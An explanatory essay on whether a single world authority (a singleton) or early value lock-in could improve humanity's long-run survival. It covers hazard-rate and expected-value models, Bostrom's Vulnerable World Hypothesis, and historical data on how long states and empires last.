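# Singletons and Early Value Lock-In as Strategies for Human Survival

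## What are a singleton, value lock-in and a survival-first rule?

Some writers on humanity's long-term future argue that a single world authority, too strong for anyone to overthrow, could protect civilisation from dangers that rival states cannot manage. The same authority might also preserve its founding values for as long as civilisation lasts. People may therefore have to accept more risk if they want to keep the ability to change those values.

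*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the choice with a hypothetical case. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. If countries unite under a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But moral and cultural diversity shrinks, a higher level of authoritarian control becomes permanent, and civilisation is worth 5% less at every later time than it would have been otherwise. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real estimates that precise.

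In this case, one supreme authority and a permanent loss of openness occur together. They don't have to, and much of the disagreement about world authorities is over whether they would.

### Singletons

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. These powers let it solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who held back alone would lose out. Arms races are the usual example and the main reason for thinking that a singleton might lower the risk of extinction.

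Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. It doesn't need a ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated action across world society, Bostrom counts the arrangement as one agency. He takes the same view of a world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept fundamentally the same values.

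The concept is thus much broader than world government, though it is stricter in one respect: a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could be a machine rather than a large bureaucracy, and it might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, but otherwise go almost unnoticed while people pursued their own aims. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he thinks Earth-originating life will more likely than not form one eventually.

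His definition requires a singleton to be able to protect its supremacy, but it does not specify the singleton's aims or require them to stay the same over time.

### Value lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most careful definition of value lock-in, in which aims stay fixed, in *AGI and Lock-in*. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to hold values fixed for millions of years.

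In their general definition, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given moment if how it would turn out was notably uncertain beforehand and far less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is a wave of space settlement in which many independent groups leave in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This would lock in the absence of a singleton.

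Global value lock-in applies the same test to values. It occurs when powerful actors who might have adopted any of many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. The set can contain more than one value system. The lock-in doesn't have to be eternal. The three researchers also use the term for periods of millions of years, provided the lock-in substantially affects how valuable the future is.

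The researchers imagine an observer who has watched the histories of millions of similar civilisations, and ask what that observer would predict. The uncertainty in question is this observer's, not that of people alive at the time, who know far less. A lock-in could therefore happen without anyone noticing it.

In an older definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020), lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues quote this definition but reject it, because applying it requires specifying who is unable to make the change and which options they have. Suppose an AI system commands the army and the police, and its only goal is to enforce a certain constitution. In one sense it could rewrite the constitution, but it will never want to. Whether change is impossible depends on whether the system's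 own preferences count as part of the obstacle, which Ord's wording leaves unclear. A definition based on probability avoids this question, because the constitution will very probably stand.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, extends the point to human rulers, who could change their views and reshape society but may never do so. MacAskill regards such cases as central to the idea of lock-in. He calls the Finnveden definition the best he knows, but notes that there is no sharp line between a "significant" fall in uncertainty and a smaller one.

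The definition has a drawback, which its authors admit, in that it covers very different cases. A ruler who rashly fixes in place a personal best guess about the ideal society has caused a lock-in. So has a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, even though it would still listen to a new argument. Most people would dread the first and might welcome the second, so calling something a value lock-in does not imply that it is bad.

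### One without the other

A singleton can leave values open, and values can become fixed in a world that has no singleton.

| | Values can still change | Values are locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A democratic world republic whose citizens can vote to revise its founding principles | A dominant world power whose AGI systems enforce one constitution indefinitely |
| No singleton | The present world of rival states | Star systems that their owners can defend against any attacker, each keeping its first settlers' values |

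Even a world dictatorship might belong in the top left cell for a while because, as Forethought points out, a dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on what to do with it. MacAskill is not reassured, since a dictator may well want to stay in power for good and would never have to hear an opposing argument. A better candidate for that cell is an institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe, which would be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building one might require some of the same mechanisms that could lock in a particular set of values, so it may not take much to move from one upper cell to the other.

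The bottom right cell depends on what strategists call defence-dominance, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to seize. Star systems may be defence-dominant at a high level of technology, because they are so far apart and because a defender could threaten to destroy whatever an attacker came for. Whoever held a system first could then keep it indefinitely. But defence only prevents conquest. For the values to last as well, something must preserve them inside each territory, such as owners who do not die or who design their successors to agree with them. Something similar could happen on Earth if two countries signed a treaty and built their military and police AI to enforce it on both sides.

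The present world sits in the bottom left. Its values can still change, but they may change for the worse, under pressures that nobody directs. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical examples include the rise of agriculture.

Two of Bostrom's own examples of a singleton do not fit the table well. In one, all cultures share the same values, and in the other, they all obey the same moral code. Such a singleton lasts only as long as the cultures keep sharing those values or obeying that code, so a permanent one is by definition a value lock-in.

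### Existential catastrophe

Whether a world authority is a safeguard or a disaster depends on what one is trying to avoid. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or could do drastic and permanent damage to that life's prospects of developing well. An existential catastrophe occurs when the extinction or the damage actually happens.

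Bostrom sorts these catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching that point. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never gets there. In flawed realisation, it gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", and achieves only a small part of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, it gets there with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

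In this list, a world authority can be either a danger or a safeguard. Bostrom gives a stable global regime that blocks new technology as an example of how stagnation might come about. He also describes a flawed realisation in which humanity misses what may have been its last and best chance to form a singleton and splinters into competing factions.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. An oppressive regime that took permanent control of the world and kept most future people in misery could be about as bad as extinction, even though humanity survived. She also points out a problem with defining catastrophe by the value that humanity actually goes on to lose. Shortly after a totalitarian takeover, nobody could be certain that a catastrophe had occurred, because the regime might yet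 collapse. Other definitions depend on what people could reasonably expect at the time, so a takeover that looked likely to last could count immediately.

Bostrom gives no figure for how much loss counts as "drastic", and a future that achieved half of its possible value would be hard to classify. The world government in the opening case loses only 5% of that value, which is nowhere near drastic, so forming it is not an existential catastrophe even though the damage is permanent. Locking in monstrous values would be an existential catastrophe, but locking in mediocre ones might not be. Supporters of survival-first thinking and their critics disagree most sharply about the mediocre outcome.

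### Hazard rates, expected value and maxipok

Arguments about survival over very long periods use a hazard rate, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if none has happened before. If the hazard rate is always 1% per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 90%. The chance of lasting a hundred centuries is 37%, and the chance of lasting a thousand is roughly one in 23,000. If the hazard rate is 0.1% instead, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is 37%.

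The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes continuing hazards from transition risks, which a civilisation runs only once. On a logarithmic graph of the chance of survival over time, the hazard rate sets how steeply the line falls, while a transition risk drops the whole line a single step. A war over the creation of a world authority would be a transition risk, but the peace the authority kept afterwards might lower the hazard rate.

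Expected value is a way to compare gambles. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. Bostrom applies the method to the future of humanity. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, about 10 million billion lives of normal length are still to come. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point then has the same expected value as saving 100 million lives.

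Calculations like this one lead Bostrom to the best-known survival-first rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. His second reason for the rule is that people may currently be confused about what is valuable, so it is worth preserving humanity's ability to recognise value and change course towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability.

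Bostrom calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. One reader of the online post *Against Maxipok* therefore objected to calling the rule false. The reader argued that no heuristic gives the right answer every time, and that one should be judged by how often it does well compared with other rules people might have followed.

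Maxipok is a survival-first rule, meaning one that ranks actions mainly by how much they raise the probability of avoiding extinction or existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* also formulates a narrower survival-first rule, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. The difference matters when judging world authorities, because a permanent and miserable tyranny would satisfy the narrower rule but not maxipok.

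Under either rule, the governments in the opening case should unite, but they should stay apart if the goal is to maximize expected value. Suppose the future without a world government is worth 100 if humanity survives the century, and extinction is worth nothing. Staying apart then has an expected value of 99 and uniting has a value of 95, assuming that later dangers are the same either way. If the risk from bioweapons were 10%, staying apart would be worth only 90, and uniting would be the better choice under both maxipok and expected value.

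## Why might a single world authority make long-run survival more likely?

In the bioweapons case, the world government removed one danger in one century but left later dangers unchanged. A lasting singleton might also lower the risk in every later century. Most of the case for creating one depends on those later centuries, because a civilisation that repeatedly faces the same risk will almost certainly succumb eventually, however small the risk is.

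### Surviving many centuries in a row

Write r₁ for the hazard rate in the first century, r₂ for the hazard rate in the second, and so on. To last n centuries, humanity has to get through each of them in turn, so its chance of doing so is the product of the separate chances:

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the hazard rate is always r, the product is (1 − r)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. Lowering r therefore prolongs survival but cannot make it permanent. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. Ord, quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, points out that this is only 5% of the time humans have already survived.

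Humanity has a chance of lasting for ever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough. The exact condition is that the hazard rates of all future centuries add up to a finite number and none of them is 100%. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens can't be greater than the sum of the hazard rates, so if they add up to 20%, humanity has at least an 80% chance of surviving for ever. If the sum is finite but 100% or more, the same reasoning works from some later century onwards, and humanity has some chance of reaching that century. The chance of surviving a century with hazard rate r is 1 − r, which is never greater than e⁻ʳ, so the chance of surviving every century is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazard rates. If the sum grows without limit, this upper bound falls to zero.

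Suppose the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that. The risks of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. The entire future is then about as dangerous as two centuries at 10% risk. Eubanks (2008) calls an equivalent period like this the "years at risk" in *Survival Strategies*, a mathematical paper on how anything might last indefinitely.

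Now suppose that the risk in each century is 10% divided by the century's number, so it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third, and so on. The first two centuries are as risky as in the previous example, but after that the risk falls too slowly to make long-run survival likely. The risks add up to infinity, so the chance of surviving keeps falling towards zero. It is about 47% after a thousand centuries and 24% after a million.

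In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, which gives a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord suggests treating the total risk as a budget that all generations share. Survival also doesn't need to last for ever, since the stars will eventually burn out. According to the forum post, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. So a singleton could in principle succeed by keeping the risk very low, without reducing it endlessly.

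Humanity might also protect itself by spreading out into independent settlements on other worlds, much as keeping several copies protects data. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on a hard drive with a 50% chance of failing each year. If the owner adds one drive every year, stores the drives separately and rebuilds any that fail from the others, the data has a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But this assumes that the drives fail independently, and any constant risk of losing all the copies at once reduces the chance of permanent survival to zero. Eubanks calls this strategy "being many". A singleton would have to rely heavily on the alternative, "being smart", in which a single system survives by getting better and better at predicting and avoiding danger.

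### What a fall in risk is worth

To put a value on these futures, Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The hazard rate is always r, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

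V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, the value of four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999v. When the risk is high, the expected future is short, so it isn't worth much, no matter how long humanity could have lasted.

In this model, cutting only the present century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. Suppose people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. If humanity survives the century, it gets v for that century and V for the rest of the future, and v + V equals v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether is worth one extra century. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also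 means a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel.

Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth more than cutting it in one century alone. Its value is f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the starting risk per century. If the starting risk is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. The value rises without limit as the cut approaches 100%. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an institution founded today could affect risks millions of years from now. A singleton that could perpetuate itself would be such an institution.

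The other way to escape the Simple Model's low values is to suppose that the risk will soon fall by itself or through some later event. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let the dangerous period last N centuries with a risk of r in each, and let the risk be a much lower s in every century after that. The value of the future becomes

V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − s)/s

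The expression (1 − r)ᴺ is the chance of getting through the perils alive, and v(1 − s)/s is what the safe future is worth to those who do, by the same sum as before. The expression in square brackets is the chance of not getting through, and v(1 − r)/r is the value of a world that stays at the dangerous level for good. So the formula is a weighted average of a safe world and a permanently dangerous one. With a risk of 20% per century during the perils, it gives these values:

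| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65v | 14v | 4v |
| 0.1% | 641v | 111v | 4v |
| 0.01% | 6,401v | 1,077v | 4v |

If the perils last 50 centuries, the level of risk afterwards hardly matters, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad concludes that anyone who thinks the present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must believe in a short period of danger followed by very low risk. Supporting that belief requires identifying something that would make the risk fall, and a singleton is one candidate.

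### Why a singleton might be the cause

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. (A speech from the Australian Treasury (2026) cites this as the risk of extinction, but the figure also covers other kinds of existential catastrophe.) He puts the natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, as Ord explained in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), and if nature had posed a 1% risk in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. Nearly all of the risk comes from what people do, especially with new technology, and it is the job of governments to control what people do.

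Risk could also fall without a world authority. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) attributes the fall to rising wealth. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible planner spends a growing share of income on safety. Risk may rise at first as dangerous technologies arrive, but it later falls, and can do so fast enough for the total risk over time to be finite.

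Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model in *High risk, low reward*, the later version of his paper. One of his objections is that societies may spend less on safety than they should. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so every country benefits whether or not it pays, and each would rather leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed the model and believe it withstands his criticism of the draft, but it still has one planner who sets policy for the whole civilisation. Real states have no such planner, though a singleton could do that job.

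Thorstad doubts that greater unity would be enough. Some countries already contain 5% or more of the world's population, so a single world actor would value its own people's survival at most about twenty times as much as those countries do now. He thinks risk has to fall by a much larger factor. But his calculation is about how much a united humanity would care about safety, while the usual argument for a singleton is about what it could enforce, since states that all care a great deal about survival may still race one another towards disaster. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the possibility that AI will put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper.

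Bostrom gives four examples of problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. The most familiar is the arms race, which is expensive even if it never leads to war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough.

Another is a race to colonise space. Bostrom bases this on a model from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonists who stop to enjoy what they have fall behind, and eventually the frontier belongs to those who can sustain the highest average speed, whatever the first settlers wanted. These colonists put everything into launching more "seeds", but on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another, so the growth at each stop goes to replacing the losses between stops. A singleton could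 make the race pointless by assigning the territory in advance.

Bostrom also worries that evolution could favor future beings that never play and may not even be conscious (*The Future of Human Evolution*). A single country could protect ways of living that are more human by taxing their rivals, but this would make it less productive, and less scrupulous countries would overtake it. Selection among countries would then favor those without such protections. Only a power with no outside competitors could sustain the policy, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

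Bostrom's remaining example is extreme inequality, in which one state or small group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. The winner might well become a singleton. He hopes people could set up a better one beforehand and share the gains more fairly.

Arms races are the most directly linked to extinction. A frantic space race or a future of joyless workers would mainly make a surviving civilisation less valuable, which may matter under maxipok but not under the narrower survival-first rule.

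### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most detailed argument for stronger central control. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, and notes that people can't un-invent a technology.

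Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely: many actors pursue money or power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

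In what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerable world, mass destruction becomes too easy. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Banning physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and once it was made, no government could have removed all the world's glass and metal.

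The spread of a dangerous technology raises the hazard rate, which must fall if civilisation is to survive in the long run. If n groups each have an independent chance p of using such a weapon in a given year, the hazard rate for that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 10,000, the yearly risk is just under 10% for a thousand groups and 63% for ten thousand. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a similar model, in which the first use of the technology ends civilisation. Suppose civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of groups. If the number of groups instead grows by 1% a year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years.

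Other vulnerabilities can lead to disaster even if everyone is sane. In Type 2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide nuclear missiles in submarines and so strike back after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of the other side could have driven both towards war. In Type 2b, the damage comes from a very large number of people each doing a little harm for ordinary reasons. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than Earth's.

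He adds a Type 0 for accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. By his definition, the people in charge would go ahead with such a technology even if they were well coordinated, because they would wrongly think it worth the risk. A singleton would therefore have no advantage unless it was also more careful or better informed.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and success would mean permanent stagnation, which would be an existential catastrophe. Slowing down particular dangerous technologies can help, but it mostly delays the danger. Changing people's motives is also hard, and even halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, since a single willing person anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe with some of them.

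That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show how far the policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

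Policing alone wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other, and it might make them stronger in war. To prevent such attacks, the world would need an institution that could enforce a ban on any state using the dangerous technology. This institution might also have to deal with a state that refused to monitor its own citizens, because if one person can start a pandemic that kills billions, a single unmonitored country endangers everyone. Bostrom thinks that policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep inventing.

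An institution with these powers would be close to a singleton, since it could disarm any state and couldn't be defied on matters of survival. It would not quite be one, because it would only have to handle the worst threats and could leave states to disagree about everything else. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would also satisfy his argument.

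Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He presents it as one reason for surveillance and global governance, and declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of life, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology captured it, there might be no rival society left to show people something better. In his earlier paper on singletons, he also warns that trying to create one by force could itself be dangerous.

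Even if the hypothesis is true, the risk of extinction could be quite low. By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Either would be worse than anything in modern history, but humanity could recover from both. The hazard-rate argument depends on a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, which Bostrom mentions but doesn't rely on.

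### Why the argument favours acting early

If the risk is one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving five centuries is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. A singleton that took five centuries to arrive would therefore come too late in about 60% of cases, however well it would have worked. In the time of perils formula, delay raises N, and each extra century reduces the chance of reaching safety by the same proportion.

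The same arithmetic can justify alarming choices. Suppose people could create a singleton now, with a 50% risk of existential catastrophe in the process, or wait five centuries and create an equally protective one safely. Creating it now gives a 50% chance of surviving until the singleton exists, against 40% for waiting. This depends on the one-in-six risk per century staying constant for five centuries, which is a much bolder assumption than Ord's estimate for a single century.

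The effect of delaying a singleton also depends on how much of the danger is a continuing hazard, such as the one from nuclear arsenals, and how much is transition risk. Continuing hazards make delay dangerous. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it happens, changing the dates doesn't change the total risk. In that case, delay matters only if dangerous inventions arrive before the singleton is founded.

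In a later version of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stopping technological growth isn't safe once a risky technology exists. They find that the rate of growth that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high, since faster growth can bring protective technologies and wealth sooner. So someone could accept that humanity should leave its dangerous period quickly and still prefer faster growth to a world authority.

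Bostrom's more practical reason for building the institutions before a black ball appears is that building them afterward could take too long. Negotiations can take decades even when everyone understands the problem. Both superpowers knew about the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, but if a blogger published a recipe for mass destruction, governments might have only hours or days to respond.

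He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone might later turn on. But he argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more reckless one in a crisis, and that even some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

Space settlement could set another deadline for founding a singleton, because it would probably be too late once independent colonists had left at close to the speed of light. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

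### What the argument needs

A case for creating a singleton early in order to survive has to rely on all of these premises:

1. The risk of existential catastrophe is high now, and most of it comes from human actions that a world authority could prevent.
2. Without a singleton, the risk would stay high for a long time or fall too slowly. Wealth, protective technology, ordinary treaties and settlement in space would not be enough.
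3. A singleton would lower the total risk by a large amount, after counting any new dangers that it created itself.
4. The risk would then stay very low or keep falling, either because the singleton lasted or because it handed over to something equally safe.
5. People could create it soon, and the danger of doing so would be smaller than the danger of waiting.
6. The future under a singleton would be good enough to be worth the extra safety. The formulas above take this for granted, since they give every surviving century the same value v whoever is in charge.

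## Would a singleton really be safer?

A singleton would remove some dangers and add others. An attempt to create it could start a war. Once established, it could govern badly, or one mistake could harm the whole world at once because everyone would depend on the same system. Natural disasters would still threaten humanity.

### The danger of creating one

If the opponents were still strong, the use of force that Bostrom warns about would probably mean a war between great powers, the kind of war most likely to end in extinction. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that only great powers are likely to use enough nuclear weapons to threaten the species. They doubt that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their current arsenals, would threaten it.

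In a paper for Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler think that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite eventually under a "world system of governance", but they take no position on how. They define this as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a close union like the EU. They find predictions of such a system in three schools of international relations. Some realists think nuclear weapons give states a reason to submit to a common power, because even a small state can now destroy a large one. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and nations want recognition as equals, and that only a world state could guarantee it to all. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and the spread of democracy to bind countries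 together until war is practically impossible.

The realist John Mearsheimer disagrees with all of this. He thinks powerful states use international institutions as tools, so other states will never peacefully give up their sovereignty to one. He also thinks the oceans make it too hard for any army to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, drones, satellites and cyberwarfare have made the oceans less of a barrier, but they leave the liberals to answer his point about sovereignty. Their reply therefore makes a singleton look more achievable mainly through conquest, which is the dangerous way to create one.

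A peaceful route would also be slow. Wendt guesses it would take about 200 years, and if Ord's one-in-six risk applied to each century, there would be a 31% chance of an existential catastrophe in that time. Bostrom adds that trying to stop a singleton from forming can be dangerous too.

### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Countries often go wrong, and Bostrom describes how other countries limit the damage. A state that stagnates or wrecks its economy may fall behind its competitors. Others may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions eventually reach it. More successful societies also give its people a model for reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and the whole civilisation would go bad with it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that rivals also weaken dictatorships from within, because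 a dictatorship has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind.

Whether a singleton is safer depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose ten societies each have an independent 10% chance per century of ruining themselves. If the ruin stays within each society's borders, the chance of all ten failing in the same century is one in ten billion, so a singleton with a 1% chance per century of ruining itself would be far more dangerous. If the mistake is instead to release a pathogen that nobody can stop, one failure is enough to kill everyone. The chance that at least one of the ten societies fails in a century is about 65%, so the singleton is much safer.

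A singleton therefore helps most in what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, where a single failure anywhere could be fatal. It does the most harm in a world where humanity would be fine as long as one society got things right.

Bostrom's partial remedy is for a good singleton to maintain a variety of societies, so that people could compare ways of living and perhaps move between them. But the centre could end this variety at any time, and no region would be strong enough to resist the centre if it became harmful.

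### Decay

A government might also start well and get worse with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that rulers with less outside competition are freer to fight over the spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. He adds that the whole system might "rot", or gradually lose its ability to adapt, a danger he thinks earlier writers on global governance have neglected.

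His clearest example is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each further change takes more work, until it makes sense to write a new program instead. Laws become tangled in a similar way, though a ruler occasionally simplifies them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Hanson is more cautious about companies, because their chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on their age. But older companies grow more slowly, and industries with only a few firms innovate much less than industries with many.

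Hanson discusses one clear exception in another post on Overcoming Bias. Generalist species, which can live in many environments, seem to have stayed adaptable for eons, even though every individual animal ages. He thinks the most likely explanation is that preventing decay always takes a lot of resources, and that the species that didn't devote enough to it died out. If competition is what removes decaying systems, nothing would remove a decaying singleton, because it would have no competitors. Hanson suspects that people who imagine a superintelligence ruling the universe forever haven't thought enough about this problem.

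All of this is argument by analogy, and Hanson's post on world government ends with questions, such as whether it would be enough to keep global institutions very simple and modular. Rot also wouldn't necessarily kill a government. A slow, rigid one might survive for a long time in a world where nothing new happened, and would be in most danger if new threats kept appearing.

Hanson has also worried about a competent world government. He thinks governments of the present kinds probably wouldn't last long if they had to run the whole world. But in his Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he suggests that a world government might be very competent if it used futarchy, his proposed system in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might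 block all rivals while the culture drifted comfortably towards extinction. The competence that kept such a government from collapsing would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

### How long states, empires and constitutions have lasted

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes over a lifetime, on 324 premodern states. It found that their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A second database, with 291 political units, gave a similar result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100, whereas a few states have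 lasted for millennia.

Samuel Arbesman (2011) found no ageing in 41 ancient empires. An empire aged 200 was no more likely to end than one aged 20. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires and reached the same conclusion. If the risk of ending doesn't change with age, lifespans should follow an exponential curve, on which the standard deviation equals the average and the median is about 69% of it. Ciliberti's empires lasted 298 years on average, with a standard deviation of 310 years. Their median lifespan was 210 years, close to the 207 the curve predicts. A formal test found no significant departure from the curve, although Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the curve is right.

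| Researchers | What they studied | Typical lifespan | How the risk changes with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE | Average of about 220 years | Stays constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over five millennia | Average of 298 years, median of 210 | Stays constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 premodern states | About 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then levels off |

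The results may differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes the data behind the Scheffer study, which he has since expanded to more than 440 states. The recorded endings include total collapses, coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Ciliberti also counts each Chinese dynasty separately, but treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one. Many such endings posed no danger to the population, and some collapses left most people better off. A singleton might survive a coup that changed its rulers.

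None of these researchers found that the risk falls as a state ages, which the argument for very long survival depends on. An average lifespan of 298 years means a 28% chance of ending in any given century. A world authority with the same risk would have only a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years.

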